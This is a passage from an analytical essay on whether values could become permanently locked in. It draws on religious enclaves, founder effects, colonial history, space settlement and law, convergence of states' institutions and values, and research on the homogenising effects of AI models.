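This depends heavily on births and on how many children stay. If each woman has *b* children, half of them girls, and a share *r* of the children stay, each generation is about *br*/2 times as large as the one before. The table assumes 27.5 years between generations, which fits the current growth of the Amish, and ignores early deaths and converts.

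| Births per woman | Share who stay | Time to double | Time from 400,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 85% | 20 years | 290 years |
| 4.8 | 85% | 27 years | 380 years |
| 4 | 60% | 105 years | 1,500 years |
| 2.3 | 85% | never | never |

The Hutterites show how quickly such growth can slow. Anderson and Engelhart report 402 Hutterites in American colonies in 1880, so the population doubled about every 20 years on average until 2024. But the number of colonies rose by only 12.6% between 2009 and 2024. At that rate, the number would take nearly 90 years to double, though this figure leaves out 39 colonies that were still forming.

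Forecasts for the Haredim have also come down. Israel's statistics bureau expected them to make up 32% of the population by 2065, but Regev and Miletzky expect about 23% if birth rates stay the same, and 18% if they fall to five children per woman. Even 23% would be only about 5 million people, or roughly one in 2,000 worldwide.

Land is another limit. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, partly to find affordable farmland, but if they grew to 300 million, they couldn't all live in small farming communities. One of Hanson's readers argues that they would have to move to cities, where contact with everyone else would lower their birth rate. They would also have to run hospitals and, despite being pacifists, an army, both of which they now leave to outsiders. Hanson notes that the dominant culture could force them to assimilate while they are still few.

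Such growth would not necessarily lead to global value lock-in either. The Amish have no central authority and often split over how strict to be, and one of the three main Hutterite groups divided in 1992. Eight billion descendants of today's Amish might disagree with each other roughly as much as Christians do now.

### Keeping alternatives alive

Enclaves may matter to civilization more for preserving other ways of living than for their potential to take over. Hanson fears that almost everyone will come to live in much the same way. If that happened, a few hundred thousand people who raised children, educated them and did business differently would show that other ways of living still worked, and others could copy them if the common way turned out badly.

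Such communities would preserve only a small part of what the world might lose. The Amish keep alive a way of farming and bringing up children, but not most of science, art or political thought. Some of what these communities preserved would not be worth copying, such as the treatment of women that Okin objects to. Under a world government, they would survive only with its permission, because they could no longer move to another country, such as Canada.

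## Do settlers carry a fixed order to new places?

The Hutterites crossed an ocean, and later a border, to keep their way of life unchanged. Most settlers have been less successful at preserving theirs. Founders can influence a place for centuries, but the order they bring changes as they adapt to the place and as people with other ideas arrive. Space could be different if the first group to reach a star system could keep everyone else out and AI could preserve its rules. An order that began in one country could then permanently govern a large share of the galaxy.

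### Founder effects in genes and societies

In genetics, a founder effect is the loss of variety that occurs when a few individuals start a new population. The biologist Ernst Mayr named it in 1942. The founders carry only some of the gene variants in the population they left, so their descendants can differ from that population even without natural selection.

If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene at home and 50 people leave, carrying two copies each, the chance that none of their 100 copies is the rare variant is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A rare variant can also become common in the new place. Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, which causes short limbs and extra fingers, is unusually common among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and geneticists have traced it there to one couple who arrived in 1744.

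Emigrants' beliefs can also differ from those of the people they leave behind, usually by more than chance would produce. Many of the English emigrants to Massachusetts in the 1630s left because of their religion. But people can adopt ideas from neighbours as well as parents, so a few founders might win over thousands of later arrivals, or the later arrivals might win over the founders' grandchildren.

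The geographer Wilbur Zelinsky thought that the first group to establish a lasting society in a place usually has a crucial influence on its later culture, however small the group. Under this doctrine of first effective settlement (1973), a few hundred early settlers can matter more than tens of thousands who arrive a few generations later and have to fit in with existing laws and customs.

The historian David Hackett Fischer made a similar case in *Albion's Seed* (1989). He traced four American regional cultures to four migrations between 1629 and 1775. Puritans from eastern England went to Massachusetts, gentry and servants from southern England to Virginia, Quakers from the north Midlands to the Delaware Valley, and families from the Scottish borders and northern Ireland to the Appalachian backcountry. By the 1980s, he estimated, fewer than a fifth of Americans had any British ancestors,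 but the regions still differed in their attitudes to schooling, violence and authority.

Fischer's account gives enslaved Africans little role, though they were a majority in South Carolina by about 1710. The economist Pauline Grosjean tested part of the account in 2014 and found that places settled by more Scots and Scots-Irish people before 1790 have more homicide today, but only in the South. If the settlers' culture behind this violence lasted only in the South, local conditions must have helped preserve it.

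### Hartz's fragments

In *The Founding of New Societies* (1964), the political scientist Louis Hartz explained why a founding outlook might stop changing. He argued that European politics developed through conflict. Liberals formed their ideas in a struggle against the aristocracy, and socialists formed theirs in a society that still remembered aristocratic rule. Emigrants took one side of this struggle with them and left its opponents behind. In the new society nobody contested their ideas, which came to seem like common sense instead of the programme of one party. Hartz called such a society a fragment and thought it would lapse into "a kind of immobility".

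His main example was the United States. He argued that its settlers brought middle-class liberalism and had no aristocracy to overthrow, and that this was why no large socialist party arose there. French Canada was a fragment of an older Europe. Its settlers left France long before the revolution of 1789, and its farmers owed dues to landlords. Britain's conquest, complete by 1760, cut the colony off from French politics. The Catholic Church ran most of its schools and hospitals into the twentieth century.

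Hartz's mechanism resembles the loss of outside pressure, except that people escape their rivals by moving away. He didn't think the escape would last forever, because he saw the rest of the world pressing in on the fragments in his own time.

French Canada changed even faster than he might have expected. Its old order had lasted two centuries but broke down in little more than a decade, without an invasion or a revolution. Quebec created an education ministry in 1964, the year his book came out, and the Church lost control of the schools. Attendance at mass fell steeply, and the average number of children per woman dropped from nearly four in 1960 to about two in 1970.

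Rogers Smith, another political scientist, objects that American politics has always had more than one tradition. In a 1993 article and in *Civic Ideals* (1997), he argues that doctrines ranking people by race, sex and religion were as much a part of it as liberalism. The naturalization law of 1790, for example, let only "free white" immigrants become citizens. By his count, most adults in the country were ineligible for full citizenship for at least two thirds of American history.

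Hartz answered part of this by arguing that American racism was a product of liberalism, because people who believe that everyone is equal can justify slavery only by denying that slaves are fully human. But Smith's account better explains why rights shrank as well as grew. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and by about 1900 the Southern states had taken it away from most of them. If Smith is right, the settlers brought some of their old conflicts with them and created new ones with the people they enslaved and the people whose land they took.

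### What the colonies inherited

The best-known statistical study of colonial settlement is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. Few Europeans settled where malaria and yellow fever killed them, and in those places they set up states to extract wealth. In places where they survived, they settled in large numbers and demanded the property rights they knew from home. The three economists argue that these early institutions persisted after independence and still affect incomes.

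Rich countries can afford better courts, so comparing countries' institutions and incomes directly would be misleading. The study instead uses historical death rates among European soldiers, sailors and bishops to predict how well 64 former colonies protected property in recent times. It then uses the predicted protection to explain their incomes in 1995. This method works only if the old death rates affect modern incomes solely through institutions. The study's main estimate is that one extra point on a ten-point scale of protection makes a country about two and a half times as rich.

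In 2012 the economist David Albouy found that the study took death rates for 36 of its 64 countries from other countries, and that it mixed figures for soldiers in barracks with those for soldiers on campaign. After he adjusted for these problems, the link between death rates and institutions was too weak to support reliable estimates. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had thrown out much of the useful data, and that their results held up if they capped the highest death rates at 250 per 1,000. Edward Glaeser and three colleagues had already objected in 2004 that the study can't separate the effect of settlers' laws from the effect of their education, because settlers brought both.

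Even if the original estimates are right, they are poor evidence that colonizers carry a fixed order with them. Britain governed both New Zealand and Nigeria and set up very different institutions in each. The study suggests that an order can last a long time once established, but that local conditions help determine what it will be.

*Frontier Culture* (2020), by Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse, suggests that settlers can also develop an outlook after they arrive. It counts the years between 1790 and 1890 that each American county spent on the frontier, meaning that it had at most six people per square mile and lay within 100 kilometres of the edge of settlement. People in frontier counties gave their children unusual names more often, which the study treats as a sign of individualism. Today, people in counties that spent longer on the frontier are more opposed to redistribution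 and more likely to vote Republican. Individualists were more likely to move to the frontier, which explains part of the pattern, but the study finds that living there also made people more individualistic.

Emigration can also change the society that settlers leave. In *Those Who Stayed* (2019), Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen used census records and passenger lists to show that people with unusual first names were more likely to emigrate from Scandinavia between 1850 and 1920. She concludes that Scandinavia would have become considerably more individualistic, and more culturally varied, if the emigrants had stayed.

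As a made-up example, suppose that 300 of a district's 1,000 people are individualists, and that 40% of them leave, along with 15% of everyone else. Individualists then make up 53% of the emigrants, and their share of those who remain falls from 30% to 23%. This change might help explain why Swedish areas with more emigration later had stronger labour movements, since unions depend on people acting together.

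### Who would get the stars

Settlers in the past could rarely keep later ones out, but MacAskill argues in his essay on path-dependence for Forethought that settlers in space might be able to. Defensive advantages such as castles and trenches were temporary because people eventually invented ways to overcome them. But if civilization had already discovered every important technology, and star systems were still much easier to defend than to attack, no later invention would remove the defenders' advantage. Groups might trade systems or give them away, but each group's final share would still depend heavily on its initial one. A carefully designed allocation could also be permanent, including any mistakes in it.

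Space settlement could begin soon after AI transforms the economy. MacAskill thinks that sending small spacecraft to every star in our galaxy and to all the galaxies beyond it would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilization might do it.

Their plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into space and make more panels, which power more mining. If each batch takes five years to process, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and panels surround the Sun. Launchers then fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever it is instructed to. The probes slow down with ordinary rockets, which are heavy, so the type of rocket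 limits how fast the probes can travel.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches, 30-gram replicators | Time to power all launches, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

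These times cover only collecting the energy, and the journeys would take up to billions of years. Settling our own galaxy would require more probes, but they could travel much more slowly.

The 30-gram replicator is the least certain part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that mass by comparing it with living things, since a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. The 500-tonne replicator comes from a detailed 1980 design. With fusion rockets, launching a 30-kilogram replicator would take about eight months, a thousand times as long as launching a 30-gram one. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts that such launches are feasible and need little energy, but warns that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could change the picture dramatically.

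80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that the people who launch the probes could choose which values and institutions to send with them. The probes might carry digital minds rather than living humans. This would be an extreme founder effect, because the senders would select every founder and could put the same ones on every probe. Most of the places ever settled might then get their first institutions within a short period.

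The founding order wouldn't have to be fixed at launch, though. MacAskill imagines the machines building radio telescopes to receive further instructions. People at home could then revise the order, if the settlers were built to obey and the people sending the instructions hadn't locked in their own values.

### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

A race for resources could begin well before anyone reached another star. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. Davidson, in a Forethought essay on economic growth as a route to dominance, suggests that a country with a temporary lead could use it to take most of the solar system, and could then probably ensure that it eventually controlled everything beyond.

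Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Its share would normally fall as others caught up. But if it first takes 90% of the solar system's resources, the others will have only a tenth of the energy and material, even if they copy every machine it has.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything. It might get only 60%, since other countries would know what they stood to lose and try to stop it. It might also win them over by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

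Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for mining Mercury gives some reason to expect a large advantage for whoever starts first. The plan takes 31 years, and most of the planet's mass is removed in the last four. A rival following the same plan four years behind would still have most of its mining to do when the leader finished, and both would need the same planet. A slower process, or one that used many asteroids, would give rivals more time to respond.

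### Is a star system easy to defend?

Nobody knows whether star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, and the machines that made settlement easy could also make attack easy. A one-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed would hit with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. If somebody launched it from four light years away, the defenders would see the launch only about two weeks before it arrived.

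But fast probes are fragile. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that hitting a dust grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram at that speed would release as much energy as a grenade. They would send 40 probes to each galaxy to be reasonably sure that one got through. A defender with years to prepare could spread dust around the system. The defender would also have a whole star's energy, while an attacker would have to bring everything it needed to occupy the system.

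Destroying a settlement could therefore be much easier than taking it. Deudney (2016) makes the same point about countries with nuclear weapons in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*. If neither side could conquer the other, the first allocation might still last, as MacAskill expects. But a group that could destroy its neighbours could also threaten them until they changed their laws or gave up territory, so holding a star system would not guarantee that its founding order survived.

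### Settlers too scattered to agree

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count permanent disunity as lock-in too. Humanity could end up united or divided until independent groups left for different parts of space, after which only division would be possible.

Distance alone makes agreement very difficult. A message across our galaxy and back would take about 200,000 years. The expansion of the universe will eventually move distant groups of galaxies apart too fast for any signal or spacecraft to cross between them. Nobody could then enforce a common rule, such as a ban on torturing digital minds, even if nearly every settlement wanted one.

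Under permanent disunity, settlements could hold very different values and some might go on changing, so this wouldn't be global value lock-in. But scattering would weaken all four kinds of outside pressure. People in a tyranny could not easily flee to another star, news of better lives elsewhere would be centuries old, and rivals might be too far away to compete with the tyranny or conquer it. Quebec's old order ended in a province surrounded by other North Americans. If a Hartzian fragment were a thousand light years from its nearest neighbour, only its own people could change it, and they might be digital minds designed to agree with its values.

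Keeping everyone together long enough to agree on some rules would avoid this. But someone would have to stop people from leaving, which is the kind of power Caplan and Somin fear.

### Deudney's case for staying home

Deudney thinks people should give up most plans to settle space, at least for the next few centuries. He expects settlements to form a "solar archipelago" of separate worlds, in which the Earth would be at a disadvantage, and thinks that space colonies are more likely to be "micro-totalitarian" than free. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) develops the argument. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan 2024) identifies four main worries in it: that weapons in space will make nuclear war more likely, that large projects there will encourage an authoritarian world state, that people will turn asteroids into weapons, and that a Mars colony will eventually fight the Earth.

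There are good reasons to expect little freedom in a small space colony. Whoever controls the air supply can threaten everyone, and nobody can leave without a spacecraft. Deudney also compares colonies to ships, which he says are never democracies. A 2023 review of his book *Dark Skies*, published under the same title, offers pirate ships as a counterexample, since their crews often elected the captain. But pirates, unlike colonists, could desert at the next port.

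Milligan sees no compelling reason to think that space will make familiar political problems much worse. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees with Deudney that unregulated expansion would be dangerous, but proposes a federal government that could grow to include the colonies. He thinks people will have to build stronger global institutions to survive on Earth anyway, and could then extend them into space. Deudney doubts that people will build such institutions on Earth, and thinks it would be even harder in space.

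Crawford's federation seems feasible within the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours, but it would be much harder to run one between stars. Deudney says little about settling other stars. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) reports that he seems to think they are out of reach and hardly considers what AI or digital people would change. His argument is therefore strongest against human colonies on Mars and in orbit, and it does little to rebut MacAskill's, which mostly concerns machines. If anything, his fear of redirected asteroids is a reason to doubt that defence would be easy inside the solar system.

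Somebody would also have to enforce the policy he recommends, and Fenwick objects that he doesn't properly consider the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth.

### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has 118 parties, forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of space or to place weapons of mass destruction there. But *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) points out that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no definite way to settle disputes. In practice, the treaty also tends to favour whoever arrives first, even without legal ownership, because later arrivals have to avoid interfering with operations already under way. The United States, which accounted for more than half of all launches to low orbit in 2025, would currently benefit most.

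The treaty is less clear about resources. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. If the treaty allows this, a company could take Mercury apart and own the pieces even though no country could claim the planet. Waller (2024) assumes that corporations are as likely as governments to lead space settlement in the medium term, which would make a ban on national claims even less useful.

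The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have set stricter rules on resources, but the major space powers did not join it. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for cooperation outside the United Nations. China and Russia are building a rival partnership around a lunar base. A UN working group is discussing the use of space resources, but it is moving slowly.

80,000 Hours suggests that countries might find it easier to agree about other star systems than about the Moon, because no government expects to gain much from them soon. For the same reason, the agreement could be easy to abandon once settlement became possible. Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, and a country with its probes ready might need only six hours to launch them.

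## Can the world lock in one set of values without a world government?

Independent states could lock in one set of values if they stopped each other from abandoning those values and people then lost the ability or the wish to change them. Governments already copy each other's institutions a great deal, but their people's values have moved apart since the 1980s. AI models give similar answers, but the evidence so far is mostly about wording and ideas rather than values, and users can partly undo this similarity.

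### Ten states with the same arrangement

Suppose ten states share an arrangement, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it for a century. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At least one will probably drop it, and the others can see how that turns out. If they copy one another perfectly, they behave like a single state, and the chance that all ten keep it rises to 90%.

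The table extends this to a thousand years. In the first three rows, a state that drops the arrangement never takes it up again.

| How the states behave | Still universal after 100 years | Still universal after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 35% | 0.003% |
| In each century, there is an even chance that they all act together | 62% | 0.9% |
| They always act together | 90% | 35% |
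| Each decides independently, but the others pull leavers back unless at least five leave in the same century | 99.8% | 98% |

States that always act together also have a 10% chance each century of all dropping the arrangement at once. Copying therefore makes states alike, but it doesn't make their shared arrangement permanent. In the last row, each state is as likely to leave as before, but the arrangement lasts far longer than it would in any one of them alone. So how long an arrangement lasts depends heavily on whether other states follow a state that leaves or force it back.

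### Why institutions become alike

The sociologist Walter Powell used to see colourfully dressed students run into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in plain business clothes. They thought that employers wouldn't take them seriously otherwise, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. In 1983 Powell and Paul DiMaggio argued that organizations do much the same. The post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* quotes the three pressures they identified:

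- Coercive: an organization conforms because somebody with power over it expects it to, as when a government adopts a lender's accounting rules to get a loan.
- Mimetic: an organization that doesn't know what to do copies one that seems successful.
- Normative: people with the same professional training bring the same methods to every employer.

An organization can give in to any of these even if the practice it adopts works no better than the old one.

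Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, apply a similar idea to countries. They imagine that somebody discovers an unknown island society. Whatever its customs had been, they expect it would soon have ministries, a census, modern schools, a seat at the United Nations and special protection for children and the elderly, because the islanders would adopt the worldwide model of what a proper country looks like.

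Such similarity can be shallow. North Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but its citizens don't have it. Meyer and colleagues call this gap between official forms and what people do "decoupling". Because of it, counting similar constitutions would greatly overstate how similarly people live.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly governments can copy each other. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines the early restrictions in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They conclude that in a severe crisis governments base their decisions on what other countries do. Some similarity would have occurred anyway, since every government faced the virus at about the same time. But they found that stronger democracies acted later and were more sensitive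 to other countries' choices, which the virus alone doesn't easily explain.

Governments may copy each other more when they adopt rules than when they lift them. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), by Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig, uses daily data on COVID policies and infections in OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. It found that governments imitated each other when they tightened restrictions but not when they reopened, according to PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*. If this is common, imitation could spread a rule around the world without helping any country repeal it. Still, nearly every government lifted its restrictions once vaccines and immunity had made the virus less dangerous.

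In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) objects that sociologists have focused on how institutions become alike and neglected how they grow apart. He argues that the same pressures can produce either result. Competition, for example, can lead a firm to copy its rival or to sell something the rival doesn't.

### Values have moved apart

Countries with similar ministries can still have very different values. Hanson's *World Value Drift* discusses 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which more than 400,000 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the countries' average answers diverged. The variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

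Values in some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia, while it rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. But countries in the same region tended to become more alike, and rich Western countries became more uniform internally as their values diverged from those in Asia and Africa.

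*Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) found a similar pattern in Europe between 1990 and 2014. The former Iron Curtain stopped being a cultural boundary as the ex-communist countries that joined the European Union moved closer to the West, while a new gap opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours. Political rivalry may help preserve differences, because people who identify with one bloc have a reason to reject what the other stands for.

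These survey results are good evidence that ordinary people around the world are not converging on one set of values. They are weaker evidence about global value lock-in, which depends on what powerful people value. Hanson calls the results "mildly good news" but thinks that the world's elites are probably much closer to the rich Western trend, and that everyone else tends to follow them eventually. He offers no survey of elites to support this. The rulers of the United States, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia still disagree about elections, religion and free speech.

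### Hanson's fear of a shared elite culture

Hanson's own theory, set out in *Our Big Oops*, is about natural selection among cultures. People succeed largely by copying each other, and harmful customs used to disappear along with the groups that had them. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them slow to change and often threatened by war, famine or disease. Neighbouring cultures soon replaced any that developed harmful customs.

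States then merged these cultures into a few hundred national ones. Hanson writes in *our eight great contests* that travel, talk and trade merged the national elites into a single culture. Cultures now rarely die out, and activists change norms quickly, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new norms help a society last. Hanson compares humanity to a driver who can no longer react well enough to stay on the road.

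He doesn't think this applies to technology. A firm can try a new machine by itself, and it loses money if the machine is useless. But one couple can't easily change the age at which their friends marry or the amount of schooling employers expect. Low birth rates are his main example of a norm that has gone wrong. He expects innovation to stop as the population falls, and the Amish-like groups he thinks will take over could then repeat the cycle.

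*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should, and the loss would matter only to people who value what liberal societies have. Hanson replied that those people should therefore care, just as Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. His reply makes the claim easier to understand but also more modest, since cultural drift no longer sounds like a malfunction that everyone has reason to fear.

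The prediction about innovation is also doubtful. It relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay, quotes the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think that progress now depends much less on population because of universities and other specialized institutions. AI could also replace the missing researchers.

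The essay is more convincing on how hard it would be to restore lost variety. A government could pay people to found unusual communities, but their children would join the majority unless the communities were very insular, and most people dislike insular sects. Governments that have tried to redesign their national cultures have mostly failed, often with terrible results.

Hanson's monoculture wouldn't be locked in to any particular values, because it would keep drifting. But if he is right, it would have no neighbouring cultures to show that its norms were bad or to replace it when those norms failed. This would be a problem even if birth rates recovered. How serious it is today depends on whether the monoculture exists, and the survey evidence suggests that it covers the elites at most.

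### How similar are AI models' answers?

People in different countries increasingly get advice from the same few AI models, or from models trained in similar ways. This could spread one outlook without any government copying another.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 models, asking each model each question 50 times. They compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are. Unrelated texts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical texts score 1.

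In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The American model GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.81, and both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise the same iPhone cases. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

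Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, that these scores make the models look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Using answers from Jiang and colleagues' models, they found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues used a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs answering the same question scored above 0.8. So the models repeat each other's ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

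Nobody has shown that people would have done better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts as a baseline, but couldn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 subjects. With a plain request, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers they could classify. When they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, that share fell to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Jiang and colleagues would like developers to train models to give varied answers by default, because otherwise much of the work falls on users. But developers could also add such instructions to every request themselves.

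### From style to opinions

AI can make people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, in which AI suggestions led Indians to write in a more Western style. The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. In another 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

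People can change their writing style without changing their values. An Indian who describes a festival in an American style may celebrate it as before. But AI help can also affect opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. The people who used this assistant leaned towards its side in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

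If developers then train the next model on what users say, the influence could reinforce itself. Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues model this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Each user has some evidence about a question and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own views, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from these more confident beliefs.

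Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. Even a popular chatbot might not meet this condition, because the weights could shrink as the number of users grows. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns without users.

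The researchers also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI adviser, using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano for both the people and the adviser. The simulated people began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, they converged on a view near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work, but the simulated people received no new facts, and 100 copies of one model probably agree more easily than 100 people do.

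The evidence from real users is mixed. Researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote in about 838,000 conversations, collected over roughly a year on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the feedback theory predicts. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

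The researchers accept that those results may have other causes. People might have started using the site for different tasks, for example. The subjects people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone can ask about abortion every day without changing their mind.

### Models that disagree about politics

AI models can write nearly the same slogan for a phone case and still disagree on political questions such as Taiwan. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's own app has refused to discuss the 1989 killings in Beijing. In 2024 Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from different regions to describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions were. The ratings tended to reflect the outlook of the models' makers. Western models also differed from one another, for instance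 on social inequality.

People who can download a model can change the values its maker gave it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and released the new version publicly. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so people who want a model with different values don't have to accept a much worse one.

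Developers also revise their principles. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. But a revision reaches all of a company's users, so it can change what the models tell them without adding variety.

Competition could also reduce these differences. A model trained on the answers of a rival's model may pick up some of its outlook along with its skills. And if every developer wanted to please the same large customers, their models might converge on whatever offended the fewest customers.

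### How sameness could become permanent

Widespread agreement becomes lock-in only if something stops people from changing their minds later. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes several ways this could happen, some of which don't need a world government.

States could sign treaties that AI enforces. Two countries might agree that every AI soldier and police officer in both will uphold a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to check that they do. Neither country could then break the treaty, even if a later government hated it. MacAskill thinks some such treaties would be desirable because they could prevent wars, but not all of them would have to last forever. If the great powers used such treaties to enforce shared values, they would resemble the states in the last row of the table, which pull back any state that leaves.

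Societies might also lock in values without any agreement between them. Moral views have often changed because young people disagreed with their parents. If people could choose the values of their children and of new AI minds, each society might give the next generation the views that were respectable at the time. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. If societies had already come to share the same values by then, there might be nobody left to disagree.

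These technologies don't exist yet, and countries still break with near-universal policies. Almost every country has joined the 1961 UN convention that limits cannabis to medical and scientific use. The ban on other uses had lasted half a century in most of the world, but it wasn't locked in. Uruguay legalized those uses in 2013 and kept its law after the UN's drug control board said that it violated the convention. Canada legalized cannabis in 2018.

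If countries that broke with a common policy did well but no others followed, or if they soon gave in to pressure to return, that would suggest the policy had become hard to reverse. It would be worse if this happened across many policies at once and the countries' leaders had also come to share the same values. Surveys of the public wouldn't show whether leaders shared values, so researchers would need to study politicians, generals and the heads of AI companies.

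Researchers could take AI writing suggestions away from Indian users after a year and see whether their old style came back. They could also test whether a reworded prompt still brings out unusual answers from each new generation of models. If the rewording stopped working even in models that people could retrain, those answers might have disappeared from the training data as well. The best human baseline for these tests would be writing from before chatbots became common, since researchers can no longer be sure that people wrote the answers they collect.
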